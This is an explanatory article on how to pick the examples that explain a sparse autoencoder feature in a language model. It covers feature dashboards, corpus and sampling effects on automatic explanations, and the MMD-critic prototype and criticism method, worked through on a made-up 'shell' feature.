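# Choosing the examples that explain a neural network feature

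## Features, dashboards and explanation by example

Explaining a neural network feature by example means showing someone a handful of inputs that activate the feature and letting them work out what those inputs have in common. Training adjusts a network's numbers without anyone assigning meanings to its inner parts, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each part responds to. They usually do this by looking at the inputs on which a feature's value is highest. Explainable AI, an older field that tries to make the decisions of machine learning models understandable to people, has developed several other ways of picking examples, most of them for classifiers (models that sort inputs into classes).

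### Units, activations and features

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. A unit is any single number in the network that a researcher can read for each input, and its value is called its activation. The simplest unit is a neuron, which is one entry in a layer's list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the easy case of a neuron whose activation is large wherever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero elsewhere. When a researcher changes this neuron's value, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue things.

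Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things people see as unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own mixture of neurons. Superposition may not be the only cause, though. The paper works through a toy model with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token correctly and gives equal probability to the other three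 tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The neuron that responds to two kinds of input therefore gives a lower loss, even though the toy model contains no superposition.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get at cleaner units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues,

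$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's list of numbers for one token, $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the $i$-th direction in the dictionary, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of that direction in the sum. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the total size of the $f_i$, and this second penalty pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Each direction is a feature and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation. For the purpose of choosing examples, then, a feature is a unit like any other: text goes in and one number per token comes out. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

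The features they describe are a good deal cleaner than neurons, though not perfectly clean. One of them responds to Arabic script. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. The share depends heavily on how active the feature is. It is 98% where the activation exceeds 5, and only 25% where the feature is barely active. Someone who read only the strongest cases would come away with a tidier account than someone who read the weak ones. (Barez and colleagues also caution that many SAE features may be illusory or have no causal role in the model, so the word "feature" guarantees less than it seems to.)

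### What a dashboard puts on the screen

A feature dashboard is a page that displays one feature. Bricken and colleagues published one for every feature in their dictionaries, and *sae vis announcement post 1* introduced a software library for building pages in the same style. Neuronpedia, a public website, now hosts dashboards like these and lets visitors search more than 50 million features and similar directions.

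The main part of a feature's dashboard is a list of top-activating examples, the stretches of text in some corpus on which the feature's activation is highest. The dashboard also shows the activation density, which is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and lists the output tokens that the feature makes most and least likely. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* also describes a box where visitors can test the feature on their own text, correlated neurons, and, for many features, a short explanation that GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 wrote after reading the top activations.

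One Neuronpedia page describes a feature with a density of 0.003%, one of 131,072 in its dictionary. The output tokens it promotes most are spellings of the word "dashboard". The page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, so at that density the feature would be active on fewer than a hundred tokens, few enough for a person to read them all. A feature with a density of 1% would be active on about 31,000 tokens of the same corpus, so a person or a sorting rule would have to choose which examples to show.

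The lists of output tokens show how the feature affects the model's predictions, but a visitor to the dashboard depends on the examples to learn what activates it. The automatic description adds little independent evidence, because a language model wrote it from the same examples. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common way of labelling features as collecting texts on which the feature activates, giving them to a language model and asking for a label that fits them all. A bad selection of examples can therefore mislead either a person or a language model.

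### A feature that fires on "shell"

Suppose that an SAE feature fires on the word "shell" and is active on exactly ten snippets in a corpus. The snippets and numbers are made up to illustrate the difficulty. Each activation is measured at the word "shell".

| No. | Snippet | Meaning | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open a shell and type the following command. | command line | 9.8 |
| 2 | The script runs in any POSIX shell. | command line | 9.5 |
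| 3 | Log in over SSH to get a remote shell. | command line | 9.1 |
| 4 | Add this line to your shell profile. | command line | 8.8 |
| 5 | She changed her default shell from bash to zsh. | command line | 8.4 |
| 6 | He picked up a pink shell on the beach. | seashell | 6.2 |
| 7 | The hermit crab moved into a larger shell. | seashell | 5.9 |
| 8 | The necklace was made of shell and coral. | seashell | 5.1 |
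| 9 | A mortar shell landed near the bridge. | artillery | 3.4 |
| 10 | The gun crew loaded another shell. | artillery | 2.9 |

A dashboard with room for five top-activating examples would show snippets 1 to 5, which cover only one of the three meanings. From these, a reader might conclude that the feature responds to command-line shells, or perhaps to Unix administration in general. In either case, the reader would expect the feature not to activate on the hermit crab snippet, and would be wrong about half of the snippets that activate it. The better hypothesis, that the feature responds to the word "shell" and most strongly in computing, also fits the five snippets, but they give no reason to prefer it to the other two.

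The top five examples are still useful. Bricken and colleagues point out that large activations affect the model's predictions more, so interpreting them correctly matters most. The command-line snippets account for 45.6 of the 69.1 units of activation in the table, about two thirds, so they give a researcher a fair idea of what the feature mostly contributes. They don't give a fair idea of how the feature would work as a detector, because an alarm with its threshold at 5 would catch every seashell snippet as well as every command-line one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* likens naming a feature after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid", because the association is real in extreme cases but a poor guide to ordinary ones.

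### Four families of examples

An example-based explanation explains a model using data points. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some authors call it instance-based or case-based. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) sorts such explanations by how the example relates to the model and to the query, the input whose prediction someone wants explained. The survey covers similar examples, counterfactuals, influential instances, prototypes and concepts. It includes only examples from the training data, on the grounds that generated ones often look implausible. Three of the families below follow its scheme. Teaching sets, which the survey leaves out, come from research on how a teacher should pick examples for a learner.

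| Family | Question about a classifier | Question about a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | Which few examples stand for a class, and which members of the class do they represent badly? | Which few snippets stand for everything that activates the feature, and which activating snippets do they leave out? |
| Near misses and counterfactuals | Which similar input would get a different label? | Which similar text activates the feature weakly or not at all? |
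| Influential training examples | Which training examples would change the prediction if they were missing? | Which training examples made the feature respond as it does? |
| Teaching sets | Which few examples would lead a learner to the classifier's own answers? | Which few snippets would let a reader predict the activation on other text? |

For the "shell" feature, one snippet from each meaning would make a sensible set of prototypes. If someone had picked only snippets 1 and 6, the mortar shell would be an obvious criticism. Poché and colleagues observe that most prototype methods never use the model, so they summarise only the data. A feature's prototypes must depend on the model, because the activation alone determines whether a snippet belongs in the pool. The survey also raises a problem that applies to any display of activating examples. A person shown two objects that are both red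 and round may think the colour matters when the model relies on the shape.

*iFlip* (2026) defined a counterfactual example for the participants in its user study as the smallest change to an input that would cause a different prediction. The label that changes is the one the model predicts, whether or not it is true. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, give the example of a film-review model that classifies "The movie is not that bad" as positive, but as negative without the word "not". An older variant retrieves the most similar existing example with a different label instead of editing the input. Poché and colleagues trace this variant to a 2006 method, in which the retrieved example is called the nearest miss.

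Finding a counterfactual for a feature differs from finding one for a classifier in two ways. A feature's activation varies continuously, so there is no boundary between labels to cross, and whoever looks for a near miss must decide how far the activation has to fall. A dashboard also has no query to start from, as a classifier's counterfactual does, so one of the activating snippets must serve as the starting point. If the "shell" feature stayed at zero on "He hid the money in a shell company", a reader would learn that the word alone is not enough to activate it, which no number of activating snippets could show.

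Influential training examples are used to explain how a unit came to respond as it does, while the other families of examples deal with what it responds to now. For an SAE feature, that history includes two training runs, one that produced the model and another that produced the dictionary. Poché and colleagues consider influential examples harder to interpret than similar ones and call for user studies to test whether people can use them.

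*Showing versus Doing* (2016) describes a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" with three examples. Random draws with replacement would produce {2, 2, 2} as often as {2, 18, 202}, and both sets are correct. But a beginner who saw the first would probably conclude that the concept is the number 2. A good teaching set has to rule out rival hypotheses as well as fit the true one. The top five snippets for "shell" have nearly the same problem as {2, 2, 2}. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) used this principle to explain an image classifier. In each trial, an algorithm picked four training images to convey an inference based on roughly 100,000.

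Of the formats in the survey, concepts are the most similar to ordinary dashboards. In that format, a method finds something inside the network and presents it through examples, on the assumption that "with a few examples, humans are able to identify the concept". Whether people can identify it depends on which examples they are shown.

### The task

The person choosing has a budget of perhaps a dozen examples, and should choose those from which a reader can predict the unit on new inputs. Write $a(x)$ for the unit's activation on input $x$, and $\hat{a}_D(x)$ for the activation that a reader expects after studying the set $D$. The task is then to find

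$$\min_{|D| \le k} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\text{error}\big(\hat{a}_D(x),\, a(x)\big)\big]$$

with $k$ around twelve. (The "shell" feature has only ten snippets, so a budget of three to five poses the same problem there.)

This is close to what *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes, where a teacher who knows the target looks for a small set of examples that brings a student near it. That overview raises the question of why anyone would teach a target that is already known. For a feature, the reason is that a computer can calculate $a(x)$ for any text, but no person yet has a description of it. $\hat{a}_D$ is harder to calculate because it depends on the reader. In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the teacher's choice explicitly depends on a model of the learner. A programmer, a marine biologist and a language model may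 well draw different conclusions from the same five snippets.

If the new inputs are random text, a reader who always answers "inactive" for the feature with a density of 0.003% will be right 99.997% of the time without having learned anything. A useful test therefore has to include text that activates the feature and text that looks as if it should but doesn't. It also needs human readers. Poché and colleagues hold that any evaluation of example-based explanations should include a user study, and they found such studies lacking across the field.

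## Which examples dashboards show now, and from where in the activation range

Anyone who wants to pick a dozen examples of a feature first needs a pool to pick from. Building it means choosing a corpus to run through the model, how much text to show around each activating token, and whether to remove repeats. Each of these decisions can change what a reader concludes about the feature, and so can the part of the activation range that the examples come from.

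### The corpus

If a corpus lacks the kind of text that activates a feature most, the feature's top examples come from the next strongest kind. On a corpus of software manuals, the list for the "shell" feature would contain only command lines. On a collection of nature writing, it would start with the pink shell and the hermit crab, and on a military history, it would contain only artillery. Each list would look coherent, but the three would lead to different labels for the feature. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that in BERT, an early language model, the same unit's top examples suggested different concepts in different datasets.

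The corpus also determines which features have examples at all. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text from RedPajama-v2 through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations of an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of a layer's features never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. When the researchers switched to the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. An empty dashboard may therefore result from the wrong corpus rather than a faulty feature. The problem was smaller for an SAE with 16,000 features, of which only about 10% activated fewer than 200 times on the web text. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data.

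van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared the Pile with C4 (another general web collection), Wikipedia and code from GitHub, taking 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each. For an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, 258 of the features they sampled had at least one activating example in the Pile, against 215 in Wikipedia. On a larger model, Apertus-8B, insisting on exactly ten activating examples per feature cut the number of usable features by 51%.

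The effect of the corpus is less clear for features that do have enough examples. Paulo and colleagues measured it with detection, a score for how well a language model that has read an explanation can tell activating texts from inactive ones. The median score was nearly the same with RedPajama-v2 (0.74) as with the Pile (0.76). Average scores were also steady in the study by van der Ben and colleagues, but scores for individual features varied a lot between corpora. The ten best-explained features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict. On Apertus-8B, the choice of corpus accounted for 50% of the variance in detection scores, while the type of SAE accounted for 11%. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a feature for programming syntax should look different on Wikipedia. But that doesn't explain the instability between two collections of general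 web text, which van der Ben and colleagues attribute to sampling noise.

Someone explaining a single feature can't rely on an average that is steady over hundreds of features. Drawing the pool of examples from at least two corpora is an easy precaution, and the page should list them. The reporting checklist that van der Ben and colleagues propose for automatic evaluations would also suit dashboards. It includes the corpus's name, size and domain, the number of activating examples, and the rule used to select them.

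### The text window and duplicates

The model under study and the reader of the examples usually get different amounts of text. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, the model processed 256 tokens at a time, but the language model that wrote the explanations was given windows of only 32. When the researchers gave the model 1,024 tokens at a time, the length used to train the SAE, the share of features that never activated fell from 15% to 5%. Small changes to the length of the 32-token window made no significant difference to the scores, although the researchers expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text.

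Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEfarer, a tool for examining models that classify text, and tried it with five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability. The tool showed the most strongly activating token with a few tokens on either side, and the students commonly asked to see the whole text. Some snippets were too short to convey the concept. In other cases, the model seemed to have misclassified an article, and the students couldn't tell from the snippet whether the model or the label was wrong.

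A student who copied a short snippet into the tool's test box could also get a different activation from the one displayed, because text outside the snippet had contributed to the original value. The example model was a version of BERT, in which text on either side can contribute. In a model that generates text from left to right, only earlier text can. A dashboard could guard against this problem by running each snippet through the model on its own and lengthening any whose activation changes much.

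Simple duplicates are easier to deal with. Web text repeats licence notices, menus and press releases, and identical passages produce identical activations, so copies tend to appear together at the top of a ranked list. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took activation examples from Neuronpedia's bulk export and ranked each feature's examples by maximum activation. It dropped snippets that differed only in capitals or spacing, and kept up to twelve, each with at most 18 tokens on either side of the strongest token.

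This rule removes copies but leaves other repetition. Meng and colleagues describe a feature that activates most strongly on the word "forever" in example after example. Twelve different sentences containing "forever" would all pass the filter, and a reader would learn very little from the last nine. Neuronpedia's explanation of the feature was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but a reader can't tell from examples that always peak on "forever" whether the feature would also respond to "eternal".

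### What the tools display

The Anthropic dashboards that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 show the top examples along with samples from lower intervals of activation. The research group EleutherAI reported in a July 2024 blog post that Bricken and colleagues had also used 49 examples from different quantiles to generate their automatic explanations. The sae-vis library adds a view that lists the features that score highest on a user's prompt.

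*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Neuronpedia's data for one family of SAEs came from 36,864 segments of the Pile, each 128 tokens long. The site supplied text samples at several activation thresholds, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations from patterns in the top-activating samples. A visitor could therefore see samples with weaker activations that the explanation was not based on.

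EleutherAI's delphi library, which Paulo and colleagues released with their paper, is mainly a pipeline for writing and scoring explanations, so its examples usually go to a language model. It shows the model 40 activating examples from different quantiles, with the activating tokens marked. Inactive texts appear only later, when a second model tests the explanation.

The table is based on descriptions from 2023 to 2026, and the software may have changed since. A dash means the description mentions no such display.

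| Tool | Top examples | Lower part of the range | Inactive examples | Diversity rule | Edited or custom input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dashboards (2023) | Yes | Samples from activation intervals | – | Spread over activation only | – |
| sae-vis (2024) | Yes | Follows Anthropic's layout | – | Spread over activation only | View for a user's prompt |
| Neuronpedia pages (2025) | Yes | Samples at several thresholds | – | Spread over activation only | Visitors can test their own text |
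| Neuronpedia bulk export (2026) | Yes, after ranking | – | – | None; users remove duplicates | – |
| delphi (2025) | Optional | Yes, by quantile | For scoring only | Spread over activation only | – |
| ConceptViz (2025) | Yes | Yes, by stratified sampling | – | Spread over activation only | Users can test their own text |
| SAEfarer (2026) | Yes, by default | Histogram of activations | – | – | Users can test their own text |

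Several of these tools show examples with different activation strengths, but none of their descriptions includes a rule for comparing the examples with one another, so a dozen snippets of different strengths could all show the same thing about the feature. The person or model interpreting the feature never sees text that doesn't activate it, unless the person thinks of some to type in.

Top-activating examples were still the usual starting point in 2026. Meng and colleagues describe summarizing them with a language model as a prominent way to explain features. Van der Ben and colleagues (July 2026) use a detection test that compares top-activating texts with random inactive ones, and their checklist gives "top-10 from a pool of 100" as an example of a selection method.

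### Ways to cut the range

A dashboard that samples from the whole activation range may divide the examples into quantiles, which each hold the same number of examples, or divide the range into intervals of equal width. Suppose that 90% of a feature's active tokens have activations below a tenth of its maximum. If the dashboard shows one example per decile, nine of its ten examples will come from that weakest tenth of the range. If it shows one from each of ten equal-width intervals, only one example will come from there. Sampling by decile better reflects how often the feature activates at each strength, while sampling by equal-width intervals shows more examples of strong activation.

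For the "shell" feature, a quantile rule sorts the ten snippets by activation, splits them into five pairs and draws one snippet from each pair. Every possible draw includes command lines, at least one seashell snippet and one artillery snippet. A plain random draw of five snippets from the ten would miss at least one of these meanings in 77 of the 252 possible selections, or about 31% of the time. The quantile rule always covers all three meanings here only because they happen to lie at different activation levels.

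### What sampling does to automatic explanations

An explanation can be too narrow or too broad. EleutherAI's post gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A reader will miss the "won't" cases if the explanation mentions only "don't", and will expect the feature to activate in many places where it doesn't if the explanation mentions only "stop".

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects such errors, in work that first appeared in October 2024. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote explanations for more than 500 SAE features after reading activating examples. The researchers then scored each explanation on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile of activation, and 100 inactive ones. They used three scores:

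- Detection, as above, tests whether a model can tell from the explanation which texts activate the feature.
- Fuzzing tests whether a model can tell from the explanation if the marked tokens in a text are the right ones.
- The embedding score uses a small model to measure how similar each text is to the explanation, and then checks whether activating texts come out as more similar than inactive ones.

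Guessing would give about 0.5 on each. The table shows the median for each kind of sample.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sampled by quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Sampling from the whole activation distribution gave higher median scores than top examples on fuzzing and detection, but top examples did best on the embedding score. The medians differ by at most 0.04, much less than the variation between individual features, where the middle half spans about 0.2 on each score.

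The breakdown of the scores is more informative than the medians. Explanations based on top examples were better at rejecting inactive texts and worse at recognising weakly activating ones, as one would expect from narrow explanations. The result therefore depends on the test. A test that draws equally from every decile favours an explainer that has seen every decile. EleutherAI found a similar result in earlier experiments with GPT-2 features, and commented that matching the examples to the test distribution should raise the scores. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest activations would never have revealed the weakness of top examples.

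Scores for individual features can change much more than the medians. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that activates on "buffer" in its various senses but also on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". Given the top examples, the explainer described the feature as being about things that separate or protect, and this explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole distribution, its explanation also covered the other words, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

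For a second feature, by contrast, the top examples produced the better explanation. They were about food, often leftovers, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89 on both tests. The explanation based on a random sample missed this pattern and instead described tokens near prepositions and articles. It scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than guessing.

The researchers chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such swings occur, but they suggest that no single sampling rule suits every feature. Since the pipeline's explanations cost about $200 per million features, a researcher could afford to generate one from each kind of sample and compare them. But automatically picking the higher-scoring explanation would be risky, because scores also vary with the random draw of examples.

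### How many examples

Paulo and colleagues also varied the number of examples, with these median scores.

| Number of examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The scores level off at around 40 examples. The researchers say this holds at least for the explainer they used, and newer models may make better use of a long list. Going from ten examples to forty raised the median scores by only 0.03 or 0.04, which is encouraging for anyone limited to twelve. Forty windows of 32 tokens make 1,280 tokens of disconnected text, which a language model can read easily but a person might skim.

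### Should top examples keep their place?

Showing top examples has advantages. They are easy to collect, because a program can keep a short running list for each feature as it reads the corpus, whereas sampling by quantile requires finding the distribution first. Strong activations also affect the model's output more, as Bricken and colleagues argued. Weak activations can be mostly noise. EleutherAI found that they tend to be less related to the concept a feature seems to represent, especially in smaller dictionaries. The food feature shows what can happen when such examples crowd out the clear ones.

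Top examples are not always clear, though clarity is supposed to be their main advantage. Meng and colleagues manually inspected 200 randomly chosen features from an SAE with about 262,000 features, trained on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For 155 of them, the top examples were too mixed to show a coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the whole sample. The study covered one layer of one model, and the researchers judged coherence themselves, so the results may not hold for other SAEs.

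A reasonable compromise for a dashboard with room for twelve examples would be to show perhaps five from the top of the activation range and seven from the rest, in separate groups with the activation printed beside each example. Readers would see the clearest version of the pattern first and then see how far down the range it holds. The exact split is a guess, because the experiments above measured explanations by language models, not what people learned.

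### How people use these displays

The two user studies give some idea of how people use such pages, though neither compared different selections of examples. Kerrigan and colleagues gave their five students 30 minutes to explore a news classifier with SAEfarer. Besides asking for longer texts, most of the students wanted to see all the features that activate on a given passage, and three wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them. Some struggled to reproduce a feature's behaviour with their own text. The researchers concluded that users need better ways to check whether they have understood a feature.

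ConceptViz, a tool by Li and colleagues, approaches that problem by showing which examples don't fit the automatic explanation. It ranks sampled texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely their meaning matches the explanation, then plots each text by its two ranks. If the explanation is good, the texts lie near the diagonal. A text with high activation and low similarity suggests that the explanation has left something out.

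In one demonstration, an expert examined a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One text that stood out from the diagonal used "plant" to mean a factory. The expert then tested the feature on new text and concluded that it responds mainly to the word itself, while associating it with botany. This is nearly the "shell" problem, and a single well-placed example exposed it. Someone reading down a ranked list might eventually have found the factory example, but Li and colleagues describe the usual review of hundreds of activation examples as slow and likely to leave people with an incomplete understanding.

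They also ran a study with 12 computer science students, all of whom already knew something about SAEs. The students rated the view containing the plot 4.42 out of 5 for helping them understand what features mean, which is a measure of satisfaction. The study had no group using an ordinary dashboard, and its published results are ratings and interview comments, so it can't show whether the plot led anyone to a more accurate reading. One participant liked being able to see texts whose activation and meaning diverged. Another wanted the tool to recommend representative sentences automatically.

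## Choosing prototypes and criticisms

MMD-critic, an algorithm from explainable AI, can automatically recommend representative examples from any collection with a measure of similarity between examples. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo designed it to pick criticisms as well as prototypes because they thought prototypes alone rarely convey a complicated dataset (*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, 2016). In slides for a talk on the paper, Kim and colleagues add that people tend to over-generalise and showing the exceptions may counteract this.

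### Measuring what a set leaves out

The algorithm needs a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, which equals 1 when the examples are identical and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The constant $\gamma$ determines how quickly it falls.

To compare a chosen set $S$ with the whole collection of $n$ examples, the algorithm calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

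$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity within the collection, which is the same for every chosen set. The middle term lowers the discrepancy when the set resembles the collection. The last term raises the discrepancy when the members of the set resemble one another, so five copies of a typical example make a poor set.

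For the "shell" feature, suppose that each snippet has similarity 1 to itself, 0.8 to other snippets with the same meaning and 0.1 to the rest. The feature has five command-line snippets, three about seashells and two about artillery. The average similarity of a snippet to all ten, itself included, is then

- command line: (1 + 4 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.47
- seashell: (1 + 2 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.33
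- artillery: (1 + 1 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.26

The average over the whole collection is (5 × 0.47 + 3 × 0.33 + 2 × 0.26) / 10 = 0.386. The top three snippets all come from the command line, so their squared discrepancy is

$$0.386 - 2 \times 0.47 + \frac{3 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.8}{9} = 0.386 - 0.940 + 0.867 = 0.313$$

One snippet of each meaning gives

$$0.386 - 2 \times \frac{0.47+0.33+0.26}{3} + \frac{3 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.1}{9} = 0.386 - 0.707 + 0.400 = 0.079$$

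### Choosing the prototypes

There are about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to pick twelve snippets from a thousand, so a program can't try them all. MMD-critic uses a greedy search. It adds whichever example lowers the discrepancy most, keeps it, and repeats until the set is full. The table shows the squared discrepancy for "shell" after each possible addition.

| Step | Add a command-line snippet | Add a seashell snippet | Add an artillery snippet |
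|---|---|---|---|
| First | **0.446** | 0.726 | 0.866 |
| Second | 0.346 | **0.136** | 0.206 |
| Third | 0.095 | 0.188 | **0.079** |

The search picks one snippet of each meaning, but it picks the artillery snippet for the last place only by a narrow margin, because a second command-line snippet would have left 0.095.

A greedy search can end far below the best possible value, but it is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of that value if the objective is zero for the empty set, never falls when the set grows, and is submodular. Submodular means that adding an example helps less the more examples the set already contains. Kim and colleagues proved that their objective, the constant first term minus the squared discrepancy, has these properties for certain kernels.

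The conditions are very strict. Jitkrittum (2017), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of reading-group slides about the paper, lists them. Similarities can't be negative, every example must have the same similarity $k^*$ to itself, and that value must exceed the sum of its similarities to all the others. On top of this, no two different examples may have a similarity above

$$\frac{k^*}{n^3+2n^2-2n-3}$$

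With ten snippets, the limit is 1/1177, or about 0.0008. The guarantee doesn't apply to the "shell" kernel because its similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 exceed this limit, and a command-line snippet's similarities to the other nine add up to 3.7. The objective isn't submodular here either, since adding a seashell snippet to an empty set lowers it by 0.34, but adding the same snippet after a command-line one raises it by 0.31.

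A narrow enough Gaussian kernel would meet the conditions for any fixed collection, but it would make the method pointless. If every snippet resembled only itself, any three of the ten would leave the same discrepancy, 0.233. The guarantee therefore covers cases where the choice of examples hardly matters. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the greedy search does find the best three snippets for "shell". For text, though, the method is a sensible heuristic, and it may be worth checking the result by swapping examples in and out.

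### Choosing the criticisms

Once it has the prototypes, MMD-critic looks for examples that they represent badly. It uses the witness function, which for an example $x$ is its average similarity to the collection minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} k(x,x_j)$$

A positive value of the witness function means that the prototypes under-represent examples like $x$, and a negative value means that they over-represent them. The value isn't a proportion. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) explains that the witness function shows where two distributions differ but doesn't estimate the difference between them.

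Suppose that a dashboard has room for only two prototypes of "shell", one from the command line and one about a seashell. The remaining snippets have these values:

- artillery: 0.26 − (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = +0.16
- other command-line snippets: 0.47 − (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = +0.02
- other seashell snippets: 0.33 − (0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = −0.12

An artillery snippet is therefore the first criticism. A reader who saw it beside the two prototypes would have good reason to doubt that the feature is about computing and the seaside.

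To choose several criticisms, the algorithm maximises the sum of $|f(x)|$ plus a diversity term, $\log\det K_C$, where $K_C$ is the table of similarities among the chosen criticisms. The determinant shrinks when the criticisms resemble one another. For the two artillery snippets, the determinant is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the pair scores 0.32 − 1.02 = −0.70. One artillery and one seashell snippet score 0.28 − 0.01 = 0.27, so the algorithm picks them instead.

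The second criticism isn't much use because its witness value is negative, meaning the reader already has more than enough about seashells. The algorithm ignores the sign of $f$, so it picks this example anyway. Ignoring the sign can matter more when one meaning dominates. Take a larger collection with the same similarities, made up of 90 command-line snippets, eight about seashells and two about artillery. With three prototypes, the greedy search picks three command-line snippets. The witness values are then +0.058 for seashells, +0.016 for artillery and −0.068 for the remaining command-line snippets, so the first criticism would be a fourth command-line snippet. A dashboard should consider only examples with positive values, which would put a seashell snippet first and artillery next.

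The larger collection also shows why a set with a low discrepancy can still leave something out. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) shows that when a small share $\epsilon$ of a population comes from a different source, the squared discrepancy between the whole population and the main source is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, while the witness values are proportional to $\epsilon$. If a meaning makes up 2% of the snippets, the factor is 0.0004 for the squared discrepancy and 0.02 for the witness. The largest witness values in a finished set are therefore worth checking along with the total discrepancy.

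### The pilot study

Kim and colleagues tested the method on people, using photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They counted a method as interpretable if a user could predict its results correctly and efficiently. According to Jitkrittum's slides, which reproduce the paper's account of the study, participants saw six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, in each question and had to decide which group a new photograph belonged to. The groups were shown in one of four ways, using prototypes, prototypes with criticisms, a random sample, or a much larger set of about 100 images per species. The first three displays contained equal numbers of images.

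Four men took part. Each used all four displays, in an order that balanced out any practice effects, and answered 21 questions. The first three questions didn't count.

| Images shown | Correct answers (standard deviation) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20%) | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41%) | 1.04 |
| Random sample | 55% (38%) | 1.31 |
| Large image set | 56% (33%) | 1.86 |

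Guessing would give about 17% accuracy. Adding criticisms raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over prototypes alone, but each question took about 20 seconds longer. One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find a group's defining features in the prototypes.

This is very little data. Four people answering 18 questions each makes 72 answers, or about 18 per display if the questions were evenly spread, so the advantage of adding criticisms would be about two answers. The talk slides list only three participants. Kim and colleagues called the study a pilot and planned a larger one. The 20-point gap between prototypes and a random sample is a little more convincing, and so is the poor result for the large image set, where seeing more examples that nobody had selected didn't help these participants.

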